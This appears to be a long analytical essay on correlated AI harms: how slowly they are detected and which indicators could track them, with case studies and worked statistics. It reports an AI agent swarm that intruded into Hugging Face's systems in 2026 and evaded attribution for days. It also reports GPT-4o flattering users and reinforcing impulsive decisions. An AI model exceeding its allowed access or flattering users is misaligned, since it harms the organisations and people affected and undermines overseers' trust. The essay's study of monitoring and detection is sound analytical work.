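There is good evidence that AI-written text influences beliefs. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. If millions of people used an assistant with the same leaning, we would expect their opinions to move in the same direction, but we can't infer from this experiment how far ordinary assistants would move them, because the one it used was deliberately biased.

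Convergence in belief can be an improvement. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. They report that belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A meter of belief diversity would have recorded this change as a loss of diversity.

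The more worrying case is when people accept a wrong answer from a source that is usually right. Hatmi describes a preprint study of 1,372 participants in which about 80% followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, and their confidence rose in both cases.

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a set of questions, get 70% right on their own, and then consult an AI that is right on nine questions out of ten. With these effects, their accuracy is 95% on the questions the AI gets right and 56% on the others, or 91% overall. This would look like a success in almost any survey. But on each question the AI gets wrong, 440 people are now mistaken instead of 300. Many of them have the same wrong answer from the AI, and they are surer of it than before. Anyone who checks by asking a friend is more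 likely to hear the mistake confirmed.

In one experiment, more than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants and then came up with their own. Heavy exposure to the AI's ideas made the group's ideas more varied but did not affect how creative the individual ideas were. The participants used ChatGPT's ideas as a starting point, whereas in the toy experiment people could hand in what it wrote. Sameness in a model's output may therefore spread much less when people only read the text than when they submit it as their own.

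None of these experiments shows whether the beliefs of a whole population are converging. For that, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions for years, record which AI systems they used, and compare them with people whom AI had not influenced. Finding that comparison group would be the hardest part, because people who never open a chatbot still read news, textbooks and messages that others wrote with one. Surveys from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could serve as a baseline, as older abstracts do for vocabulary, but much else has changed since then. If more people hold a particular wrong belief today than in 2022, they may have got it from a chatbot, a politician or a popular video.

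## How long do correlated AI harms go unnoticed, and why?

If a wrong belief spreads over several years, nobody may ever trace it to a chatbot. Faults that reach users within hours are easier to study, because the companies responsible have sometimes published the dates. Even these faults can take weeks to recognise, whereas PJM's operators had the imbalance in Virginia under control after nine minutes.

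The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a harm until someone recognises it as one shared problem. During that time, somebody usually sees a single case without thinking much of it. After the problem is recognised, somebody still has to trace it to a model or its operator (or, if the operator is obvious, to the change that caused it), and the public has to hear about it. These two steps can happen in either order, since a company can announce a break-in before anyone knows who was behind it.

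Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have usable dates:

| Stage | GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Claude's quality faults, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 24 April | 5 August, with further faults on 25 and 26 August | 11 July |
| First observation | Before release, by some testers | Early August, by users | 11 to 13 July, by the victim |
| Recognition as one problem | 27 April | Late August | By 16 July, probably by 13 July |
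| Attribution | 27 April | 2 to 12 September | 20 July |
| Public disclosure | 27 April, more fully on 29 April | By 9 September, in full on 17 September | 16 July (intrusion), 21 July (whose agents) |
| From start to recognition | 3 days | 3 to 4 weeks | 5 days at most |
| From start to attribution | 3 days | 4 to 5 weeks | 9 days |

The first two cases were faults that reached many users, while the third was an intrusion. One company noticed the intrusion within days, and most of the delay came before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

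### A flattering update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first full statement on the matter.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new version of its model before release. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test against the old version, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI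 released the new version because it gave the good test results more weight than the experts' concerns.

A larger A/B test would only have produced the same result with more confidence, because people often like flattery, so this harm raised the score. OpenAI had also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

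After the release, users complained widely. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on X that day. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a fuller statement on its website late on 29 April.

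Three days is a short time for a harm like this to go unnoticed. GPT-4o's flattery showed in ordinary conversations, and the model changed for everyone within two days, so users could easily compare it with what they remembered. The likely cause was also obvious to OpenAI, because it had just replaced the model. If GPT-4o had become equally flattering through a year of small updates, there might have been no particular day when people noticed.

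### Three faults that looked like random noise

In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models got worse for some users, and the company needed about a month to find out why. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. The second began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third began a day later, when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 that they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had masked a deeper bug for about eight months.

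On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The fault peaked at 0.18% of requests to the same model through Amazon's cloud service and affected almost none through Google's.

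Users had complained since early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. The company gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis:

- Its tests were noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.
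- Each fault had different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other.
- When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

The first fault was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so each group had good reason to doubt the other.

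On 2 September, engineers reversed the change that caused the second fault. They deployed a fix for the first on 4 September and dealt with the third in steps until 12 September. They could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. On 9 September, the blogger Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the Sonnet 4 fault, which had by then lasted almost a month.

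In a similar case, three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Accounts differ on how long the episode lasted. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* refers to reports over the past month, InfoQ to six weeks of complaints, and Willison (2026) to two months of them.

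After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. In 2026 the model worked normally, but the software around it had faults. A change on 26 March was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Instead, the software kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Even continuous tests would have missed this if they tested only the model.

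### An intrusion with a known victim and an unknown source

An intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later identified about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI confirmed these figures.

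Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dated the detection of the attack to earlier that week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection nearer to 11 July. By either account, Hugging Face knew within days that it was dealing with one intrusion by AI agents, but it did not know which model was behind them.

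OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini's summary of OpenAI's report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence of their own agents' involvement on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day. The company has since conceded that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. Sources in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, give slightly different dates. They date the first clues in OpenAI's logs to 18 or 19 July and the first contact between the companies to around 20 July. OpenAI said that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not list them.

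The start date is debatable too. According to Forlini, the activities that led up to the intrusion began in May. Measured from then, attribution took about two months instead of nine days.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events in its own log and could see that they belonged together, a great advantage that the users of GPT-4o and Claude lacked. If the same events had been spread over 17,000 companies, each would have had one odd log entry and probably no reason to call anyone.

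### When agreement looks like confirmation

People often use a second AI system to check the first for errors. If both have the same flaw, this can let errors go unnoticed for longer. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that correlated failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement. Several agents reach the same conclusion with high confidence, none raises a problem, and the person in charge infers that the checking works.

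Suppose an insurer has three AI reviewers check 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Each reviewer approves all the honest claims and wrongly approves 10% of the fraudulent ones. A manager looks into every claim the reviewers disagree on.

| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent claims that all three reject | 72.9 | 90 |
| Fraudulent claims that split the reviewers | 27 | 0 |
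| Fraudulent claims that all three approve | 0.1 | 10 |

The manager gets 27 warnings that individual reviewers make mistakes when the reviewers are independent, and none when they are identical. Identical reviewers also let through a hundred times as many fraudulent claims. They agree 100% of the time, which the manager may well report as a sign of quality.

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns, since Kim and colleagues found that they often, but not always, choose the same wrong answer.

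Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations, and adding checks that use a different kind of method, such as human review or fixed rules. The second suggestion is more practical. In the example, all three identical reviewers approve 910 claims, so a manager who treated agreement as a warning sign would have to read 91 claims for each fraud. Reading only the unusual claims would save work if someone could tell which ones are unusual in a way that affects the model's judgement.

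### One case per victim

A person affected by a shared error usually sees only their own case. If a fault spoils 0.8% of answers at random, someone who asks 20 questions a day gets a bad one about every six days, which is hardly worth reporting. During the Claude Code episode of 2026, users assumed the problem was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). A programmer who has just rewritten the instructions would naturally think so.

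Programmers compare their experiences online, but a job applicant rejected by five employers gets five separate emails and has no reason to think that the same model led to all five rejections. Researchers could follow applicants across 156 employers only because a single vendor, pymetrics, held the records.

Most such records are private. An outsider who suspects a shared fault can collect complaints but cannot look up how often the model makes that mistake. Even inside a company, access can be limited for good reasons, as it was for Anthropic's engineers. Opening the logs more widely would shorten some delays but reduce users' privacy, so Anthropic says it will build tools to investigate feedback without reducing privacy.

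Companies may also not read the logs they have. Sources familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence was split between two companies, one with a record of what the agents did to it and the other with the means to find out whose agents they were.

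### How many answers it takes to notice a small rise

Even an operator with complete logs has to distinguish a new fault from existing errors. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake in 1.0 of every 10,000 answers, and an update raises this to 1.2. If 500 million people each get one answer a week, the update causes 10,000 more mistakes a week. How many answers does the operator have to check to detect the increase?

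Let p₀ be the old error rate, p₁ the new one and N the number of answers checked. The operator expects Np₀ mistakes at the old rate. When mistakes are rare and independent, their number typically varies by about the square root of what we expect, so the standard deviation is √(Np₀). By a common convention, the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, divided equally between unusually high and unusually low counts. This puts the upper alarm line 1.96 standard deviations above the expected number. The operator also wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate really has risen, so the new expected number, Np₁, must be 0.84 of its own standard deviations above the line. Together these give

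N(p₁ − p₀) = 1.96√(Np₀) + 0.84√(Np₁)

Dividing by √N and by the difference in rates gives

√N = (1.96√p₀ + 0.84√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀) = (0.0196 + 0.0092) / 0.00002 = 1,440

N is the square of this, or about 2 million correctly labelled answers. In a sample that size, the operator expects about 207 mistakes at the old rate and 249 at the new one. The alarm line is at about 235 mistakes.

This assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 4.3 million answers from before the update and the same number from after it. Detecting a doubling of the rate, from 1 to 2 per 10,000, would take only about 100,000 answers if the old rate were known exactly.

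At 500 million answers a week, 2 million arrive in about 40 minutes, but labelling them correctly is hard. At one minute per answer, the job would take one person about twenty working years. An automatic labeller is much faster but makes its own mistakes. If it catches every real error and also flags one correct answer in 1,000, the measured rate rises from about 11.0 to 11.2 per 10,000, and the sample needed grows to about 22 million. If the labeller's false flags drifted from 1.00 to 1.02 per 1,000, the measured rate would rise by the same amount as it does from the update's fault. If the labeller is an AI model that shares the flaw, it will mark the wrong answers as correct, and a larger sample will not reveal them.

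The operator needs more answers when errors cluster by user. Suppose each user contributes 20 answers, and the errors within one user's answers have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because that user's requests keep going to the same server. The formula for the effective number gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), so those 20 answers carry as much information as about 7 independent ones. The operator then needs about 6 million answers instead of 2 million.

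The same arithmetic suggests why complaints about Claude were hard to interpret until the end of August. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users normally give a thumbs-down to 5% of the answers they rate, and to 10% of those from a wrong server. When 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server, the overall thumbs-down share rises from 5% to 5.04%, and detecting the change takes about 2.3 million ratings. When 16% do, the share rises to 5.8%, and detecting the change takes about 6,000 ratings.

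Some errors are much easier to catch because they almost never occur when a model is working properly. Thai characters practically never appear in an answer about English grammar, for example, so a single case is suspicious. If a fault causes this in 0.2 of every 10,000 answers, there is an 80% chance of at least one case in 80,000 answers. Anthropic reversed that fault after eight days, but took 30 days to deploy a fix for the fault that sent requests to the wrong servers. The comparison is rough because complaints about the other faults were already rising by then, but a shorter delay makes sense for an error that is easier to spot. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, but nobody can write an equally simple test for advice that is slightly too agreeable.

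### The harms that are missing

A table of detected harms, like an incident database, cannot show how long harms usually go unnoticed, because it leaves out those that nobody has noticed. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this. Suppose a new shared fault starts each month for two years, and people notice half of the faults after one month and the other half after three years. At the end of the two years, every fault in the table has a delay of one month, although the true average is 18.5 months.

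The harms in these three cases were also unusually easy to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI could look up when they had changed their systems, and both had many users who complained loudly. Hugging Face had security staff and its own logs. A patient whom several diagnostic models misclassify as healthy has none of these advantages, and may learn of the error years later or not at all. Delays are plausibly longer in such cases, but the table contains no evidence either way.

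The record of known cases also leaves out faults that people enjoy. GPT-4o's flattery was noticed because it was crude enough to annoy many of the people it flattered. An equally agreeable but more tactful model might have kept its good ratings.

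## Which indicators could cover AI deployment as a whole?

A regulator cannot rely on complaints to find faults that users enjoy. Other indicators can be *direct indicators*, which measure the vulnerability or harm itself, or *proxy indicators*, which measure something thought to change with it. Researchers and authorities have proposed or tried five main kinds: market concentration, shared tests, developers' usage data, incident counts and statistical signs of instability.

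### Counting vendors

The simplest proxy is how much of the market a few suppliers control. Economists usually measure this with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly has an index of 1. Ten vendors with 10% each have an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The inverse, 1/H, is another effective number. It gives the number of equally large vendors that would produce the same index, which is 10 in this example. If one vendor has 55% and nine have 5% each, the index is 0.325 and the effective number is about 3.

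Ten equal vendors protect against shared errors only if their models fail independently. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for correlated errors the ten vendors are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones.

Market shares and correlation also fit into one formula. Suppose we weight each vendor's error by its market share. The variance of the weighted average is then σ²[H + ρ(1 − H)], because the vendors' own variances contribute H and the pairs of vendors contribute ρ times the remainder. So

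effective number of independent vendors = 1 / [H + ρ(1 − H)]

Replacing the ten vendors with twenty equal ones would halve H but raise the effective number only from 1.8 to 1.9. Lowering the correlation among the original ten from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the effective number to 2.7.

Evidence on language models suggests that coming from the same company is a weak predictor of shared errors. On the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement among wrong answers, having the same company added only about 2 percentage points to agreement after they controlled for accuracy.

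Even market shares are hard to obtain. The best public figures come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the FSB summarises. The three most frequently named model providers received 18% of mentions in 2022 and 44% in 2024. A top-three share limits the Herfindahl index to a range of values. The 2022 figure is compatible with an effective number of providers between about 17 and 93, and the 2024 figure with one between about 5 and 15. These ranges don't overlap, so concentration among the named providers rose, whatever the shares of those outside the top three. But the surveys count mentions, so a model that drafts emails counts as much as one that approves loans.

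The result also depends on whether we count vendors of finished products or vendors of the models inside them. Suppose ten equally large vendors sell software for screening job applicants. If six build on one model, three on another and the last on a third model, the index for models is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and the effective number falls from 10 to about 2. Customers may not know which model their supplier uses. A firm can also download a model with published parameters and run it without a contract, so no vendor has a complete list of users.

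Concentration does at least change before any harm occurs, though it doesn't show whether there is a flaw.

### Giving every model the same test

A more direct approach is to put the same questions to all widely used models every month and record which ones fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure for this called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. In a simplified version, in which each model gives a single answer, it is

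CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. By chance, they choose the same wrong option in a third of those joint errors, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also registers when two models give probability to the same wrong option.

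By this measure, language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The same study found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is another reason not to use one model to grade another.

Tieman and Markou ask each model the same question several times and leave out pairs of answers that are both right. Suppose two models answer a question five times each, which gives 25 pairs. One model is wrong three times and the other twice, always with the same wrong option. Both answers are then wrong in the same way in six pairs, and at least one is wrong in 19, so the score is 6/19, or 32%.

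Whether 32% is high depends on the question. If wrong answers normally spread evenly over three wrong options, models with these error rates would score about 11% by chance. If one option is so tempting that other models' wrong answers match 90% of the time, they would score 28%. The excess over chance shrinks from 21 percentage points to 3, although the two models' behaviour is the same in both cases. A regulator who replaced the questions every month could therefore see the score change only because the questions changed.

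The tests also have to be large. Suppose two models each make mistakes on 5% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 2.6% of questions, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. A thousand questions would easily be enough to detect that difference, since both models would fail on about 26 of them instead of 2 or 3. But if the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected number of joint failures would only rise from 26 to 31, which is within ordinary variation. By the method used earlier for detecting a small rise in errors, the regulator would need almost 10,000 questions to detect that change.

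Existing studies are often much smaller. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 46 difficult science questions to look for confident errors that models from different companies share. All four models got the same six questions wrong. For one pair, there were only twelve questions that both models got wrong, and the excess of matching answers was not statistically significant. Some questions may also have been faulty, in which case the models' shared errors were errors only according to the answer key.

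Real use differs from any such test because people ask vague questions, upload their own documents and argue with the answers. Companies also add instructions, search tools and memory to the models they buy, and these additions can remove a shared fault or create one, as in the Claude Code episode of 2026. Testers could instead buy the finished products and use them like ordinary customers. This would cost more, and personalised products might respond differently to each tester.

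Anyone with access to the models can run joint-failure tests, so the data doesn't have to stay with the developers. The results can also arrive before a fault does much harm, which makes them the most promising of the five kinds. But the tests can't reveal a latent exposure unless one of the questions happens to trigger it.

### What developers know about use

To choose the right test questions, we'd have to know what people use AI for, and developers know this best. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude summarises users' conversations, groups similar ones and gives each group a title. To protect users' privacy, analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and Clio leaves out groups with too few users. Since February 2025, Anthropic has used Clio for the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each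 occupation.

Data of this kind could show where a flaw would do the most damage before it does any. Suppose that people ask chatbots 2 million questions about tax each week, and that shared tests find the leading models all wrong on 1.5% of such questions. About 30,000 questions a week would then get a wrong answer that a second chatbot would confirm. Estimating this requires both the number of questions and the shared error rate.

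But each developer sees only its own users. In Anthropic's first index, 37% of conversations with Claude were about computing and mathematical work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned computer programming. The categories differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably reflects different customers. If ChatGPT had 90% of the two products' combined use and Claude 10%, the overall share would be about 7%. If the split were 70 to 30, it would be 14%. To work out the actual share, an outsider would need comparable figures for each product's total use. The result would still leave out the models that people run on their own computers.

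Separate data sets also hide the people for whom every system fails, because no company can connect its records with another's. Usage data don't show whether the answers were right, so a large group of conversations about drug doses looks the same whether the doses given were correct or not.

Public statistics fill only a small part of the gap. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and publishes the results every two weeks, making its survey one of the most frequent sources available, according to the FSB. Other proxies are job advertisements and patents. The AI-related share of patent applications from the largest American banks grew for much of the past decade and then levelled off, but this is weak evidence that their use of AI has levelled off too.

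### Counting incidents

Incident counts measure harm more directly. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects public reports of harm and near misses, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. Both depend on somebody noticing a harm, connecting it with AI and publishing it, so they are subject to all the delays described in the previous section.

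Legal reporting duties could add cases that never reach the news. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), so this duty will have little effect before then. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

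California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, so as of late 2026 there is no public total.

These laws aim at severe events. SB 53's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a flaw shared by several chatbots made 10 million people miss a tax refund of $10 each, the total loss of $100 million would fall well below California's threshold, and nobody would lose enough to contact a journalist. GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's faults of 2025 would probably not have met either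 law's definition.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The tax error could be one incident, because it has one cause, or 10 million. If it counts as one, it adds no more to the total than a chatbot that insulted a single customer. The number of incidents also grows with AI use. If use triples while incidents double, the rate per use falls by a third, but the graph on the database's front page still goes up.

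The FSB suggests that authorities analyse customer complaints for early signs of AI-related fraud and disinformation. Analysing complaints could also work for other small harms, since complaints take less effort to file than incident reports and may show a pattern sooner. They would not help with the tax refund, because people rarely complain about money they don't know they are owed.

### Signs of an approaching breakdown

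All the indicators so far require someone to decide what kind of failure to look for. Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to avoid this by looking for signs that many different systems might show before a sudden change, such as a clear lake turning murky. In models, a system close to such a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this *critical slowing down* in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

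Suppose that x(t) is the distance of some quantity from its usual level on day t, for example the share of AI-written reports that editors send back. A simple model is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Here φ is the part of a deviation that is still there a day later. With φ = 0.5, a deviation halves in one day. With φ = 0.9, it takes more than six days. The noise is independent of x, so the variance V must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Solving for V gives

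V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

With σ² = 1, the variance rises from 1.33 when φ is 0.5 to 5.26 when φ is 0.9. An observer could therefore watch for growing fluctuations, or for successive values becoming more alike, without knowing the cause. In theory, both appear before the breakdown.

Scheffer and colleagues gave encouraging examples, including a study in which successive values became more alike before all eight of the ancient climate shifts it examined. But researchers had chosen these cases because a shift had occurred. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this to a 1960s trial in California. A witness told the court that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. This didn't prove the defendant guilty, because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

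To test this, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population in constant conditions. Nothing pushed it towards a tipping point, but a run of bad luck occasionally wiped it out. In the 266 simulated populations that collapsed, the usual warning signals tended to rise beforehand. This happened because a population has to move quickly in one direction to escape the pull of its stable level, and several moves in the same direction look like slow recovery. The signals were not successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover when the warning appeared.

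The error rates can be severe even when a system really is approaching a tipping point. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) estimated them for a simulated population and for models fitted to two real data sets, on water fleas in a laboratory and on an ancient glaciation:

| | Simulation | Water fleas | Glaciation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes detected by rising variance, with 5% false alarms | 25% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
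| Crashes detected by fitting a model of the tipping point, with 5% false alarms | 61% | 34% | 100% |
| False alarms from rising variance, if it is to detect 90% of crashes | 49% | 81% | 93% |

In the last two columns, variance did about as well as an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time. Suppose a regulator uses an alarm with the 49% false-alarm rate to watch 1,000 AI deployments, ten of which are heading for a breakdown. The alarm correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 485 of the other 990.

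According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), stable movements elsewhere in a system can also mask the growing variance, so the absence of a clear signal doesn't show that the system is safe. If we add an unrelated quantity with a variance of 20 to the example above, the total variance rises only from 21.3 to 25.3, which is easy to overlook. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that both signals can also rise without any tipping point if the outside disturbances change. Judging by *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), the method hasn't given beekeepers useful warnings either.

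A more basic problem for AI is that these signals can't predict a shift caused by a sudden, lasting change from outside, as Scheffer and colleagues themselves note. Many shared AI faults begin that way, with a new model or a changed server setting. GPT-4o's behaviour changed on 24 April 2025 because OpenAI replaced the model, not because it had gradually become less stable in the weeks before.

The method works better for slow processes, such as reviewers checking AI output less carefully each month. *Human Values Matter* (2026) applied it to simulated communities of language-model agents. The correlation between successive deviations was 0.985 in one version of the community and 0.958 in another. In the simple model above, a disturbance would take about 46 steps to halve in the first case and 16 in the second. But researchers can't easily rerun the real economy under the same conditions,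 as they can a simulated community.

Scheffer and colleagues also describe a more active test, which is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. A company could plant a harmless mistake in AI-written documents and measure how long its staff take to correct it. If that time grew from one day to a week over a year, the company would learn something useful without having to interpret noise.

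Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *From patterns to predictions*, doubt that truly general warning signals exist and recommend studying the particular system. In a simulation, for example, basic knowledge of births and deaths among North Atlantic cod let ecologists predict a collapse twice as accurately. Researchers also need a record of normal behaviour for comparison, but nobody has kept one for most uses of AI, and each new model may change what is normal.

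### Outages are the exception

Service outages are one kind of correlated AI failure that has a good meter. When a provider's service goes down, everyone who depends on it loses it at the same time, and both the provider and its users know within minutes. Each request either gets an answer or doesn't, so engineers can count the failures and add them up across customers. Contracts often specify a limit, such as 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Customers can also notice a failure on their own, and public websites that collect their reports often show an outage quickly.

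A wrong answer has no comparable unit, because the server records it as a success and somebody has to know the right answer to count it as a failure. Even for outages, the number of failed requests measures lost service, not harm. A thousand failed requests from a hospital may matter much more than a million failed requests for poems.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | When it moves | Main weakness |
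| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor concentration | Market shares | Vendors, their customers and some regulators | Before the harm | Models from different vendors share errors |
| Shared tests | Joint failures on set questions | Whoever runs the tests | Before, if a question triggers the flaw | Tests differ from real use |
| Usage data | What people use a model for | Each developer, for its own users | Before | Doesn't show whether answers are right |
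| Incident counts | Harms that someone noticed and reported | Public databases and regulators | After | Small, scattered harms are missing |
| Early-warning statistics | Slower recovery and larger fluctuations | Whoever has a long series of measurements | Before, in theory | Many false alarms, and no warning of sudden changes |
| Outages | Failed requests | Providers and, in part, their users | Within minutes | Says nothing about wrong answers |

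### Weights, limits and targets

Combining these indicators into a single number requires deciding how much each kind of harm counts. Suppose AI systems cause 100 serious misdiagnoses and 10,000 wrongful rejections of job applicants in one year, and 150 misdiagnoses and 8,000 rejections the next. If one misdiagnosis counts as much as 10 rejections, the total falls from 11,000 to 9,500. If it counts as much as 100, the total rises from 20,000 to 23,000. The total rises whenever a misdiagnosis counts as much as more than 40 rejections, and we can't determine by measurement whether it should.

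No one knows a safe range for these indicators either. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl index exceeds 0.18 (they write it as 1,800). They chose that limit to assess mergers and competition, and a market with ten equal vendors is well below it even if all their models make the same mistakes. Error correlation has no official limit. A correlation of 0.5 might be harmless among programs that suggest films but intolerable among programs that read X-rays. Setting limits from experience would require a record of failures at different levels of correlation, including the harmful failures that the limits are meant to prevent.

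Any indicator that regulators act on would also change how companies behave. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If regulators limited concentration, a bank could sign a contract with a second AI vendor and hardly use it. If they published incident counts, companies might become slower to call something an incident.

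Developers could game joint-failure tests too. Suppose two models choose the same wrong option on 5% of questions. One developer could make its model pick at random among three wrong options on those questions. The rate of matching errors would fall from 5% to 1.7%, although both models would be wrong as often as before. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

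Scheffer and colleagues point out that when traders in financial markets discover a predictable pattern, they profit from it until it disappears. A published indicator of AI-driven market risk could lose its predictive value in the same way, even if nobody set out to manipulate it.

### One index or a panel?

Instead of relying on a single index, authorities can read a panel of indicators side by side. The FSB recommends this for finance, on the grounds that proxies are safer to interpret together than one at a time. With a panel, nobody has to convert different harms, such as misdiagnoses and job rejections, into a common unit. A panel is also harder to game, because a sham contract with a second vendor wouldn't improve a bank's results on a shared test. Disagreement between indicators can also be informative. If concentration falls while joint failures rise, for example, the new vendors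 are probably selling much the same thing.

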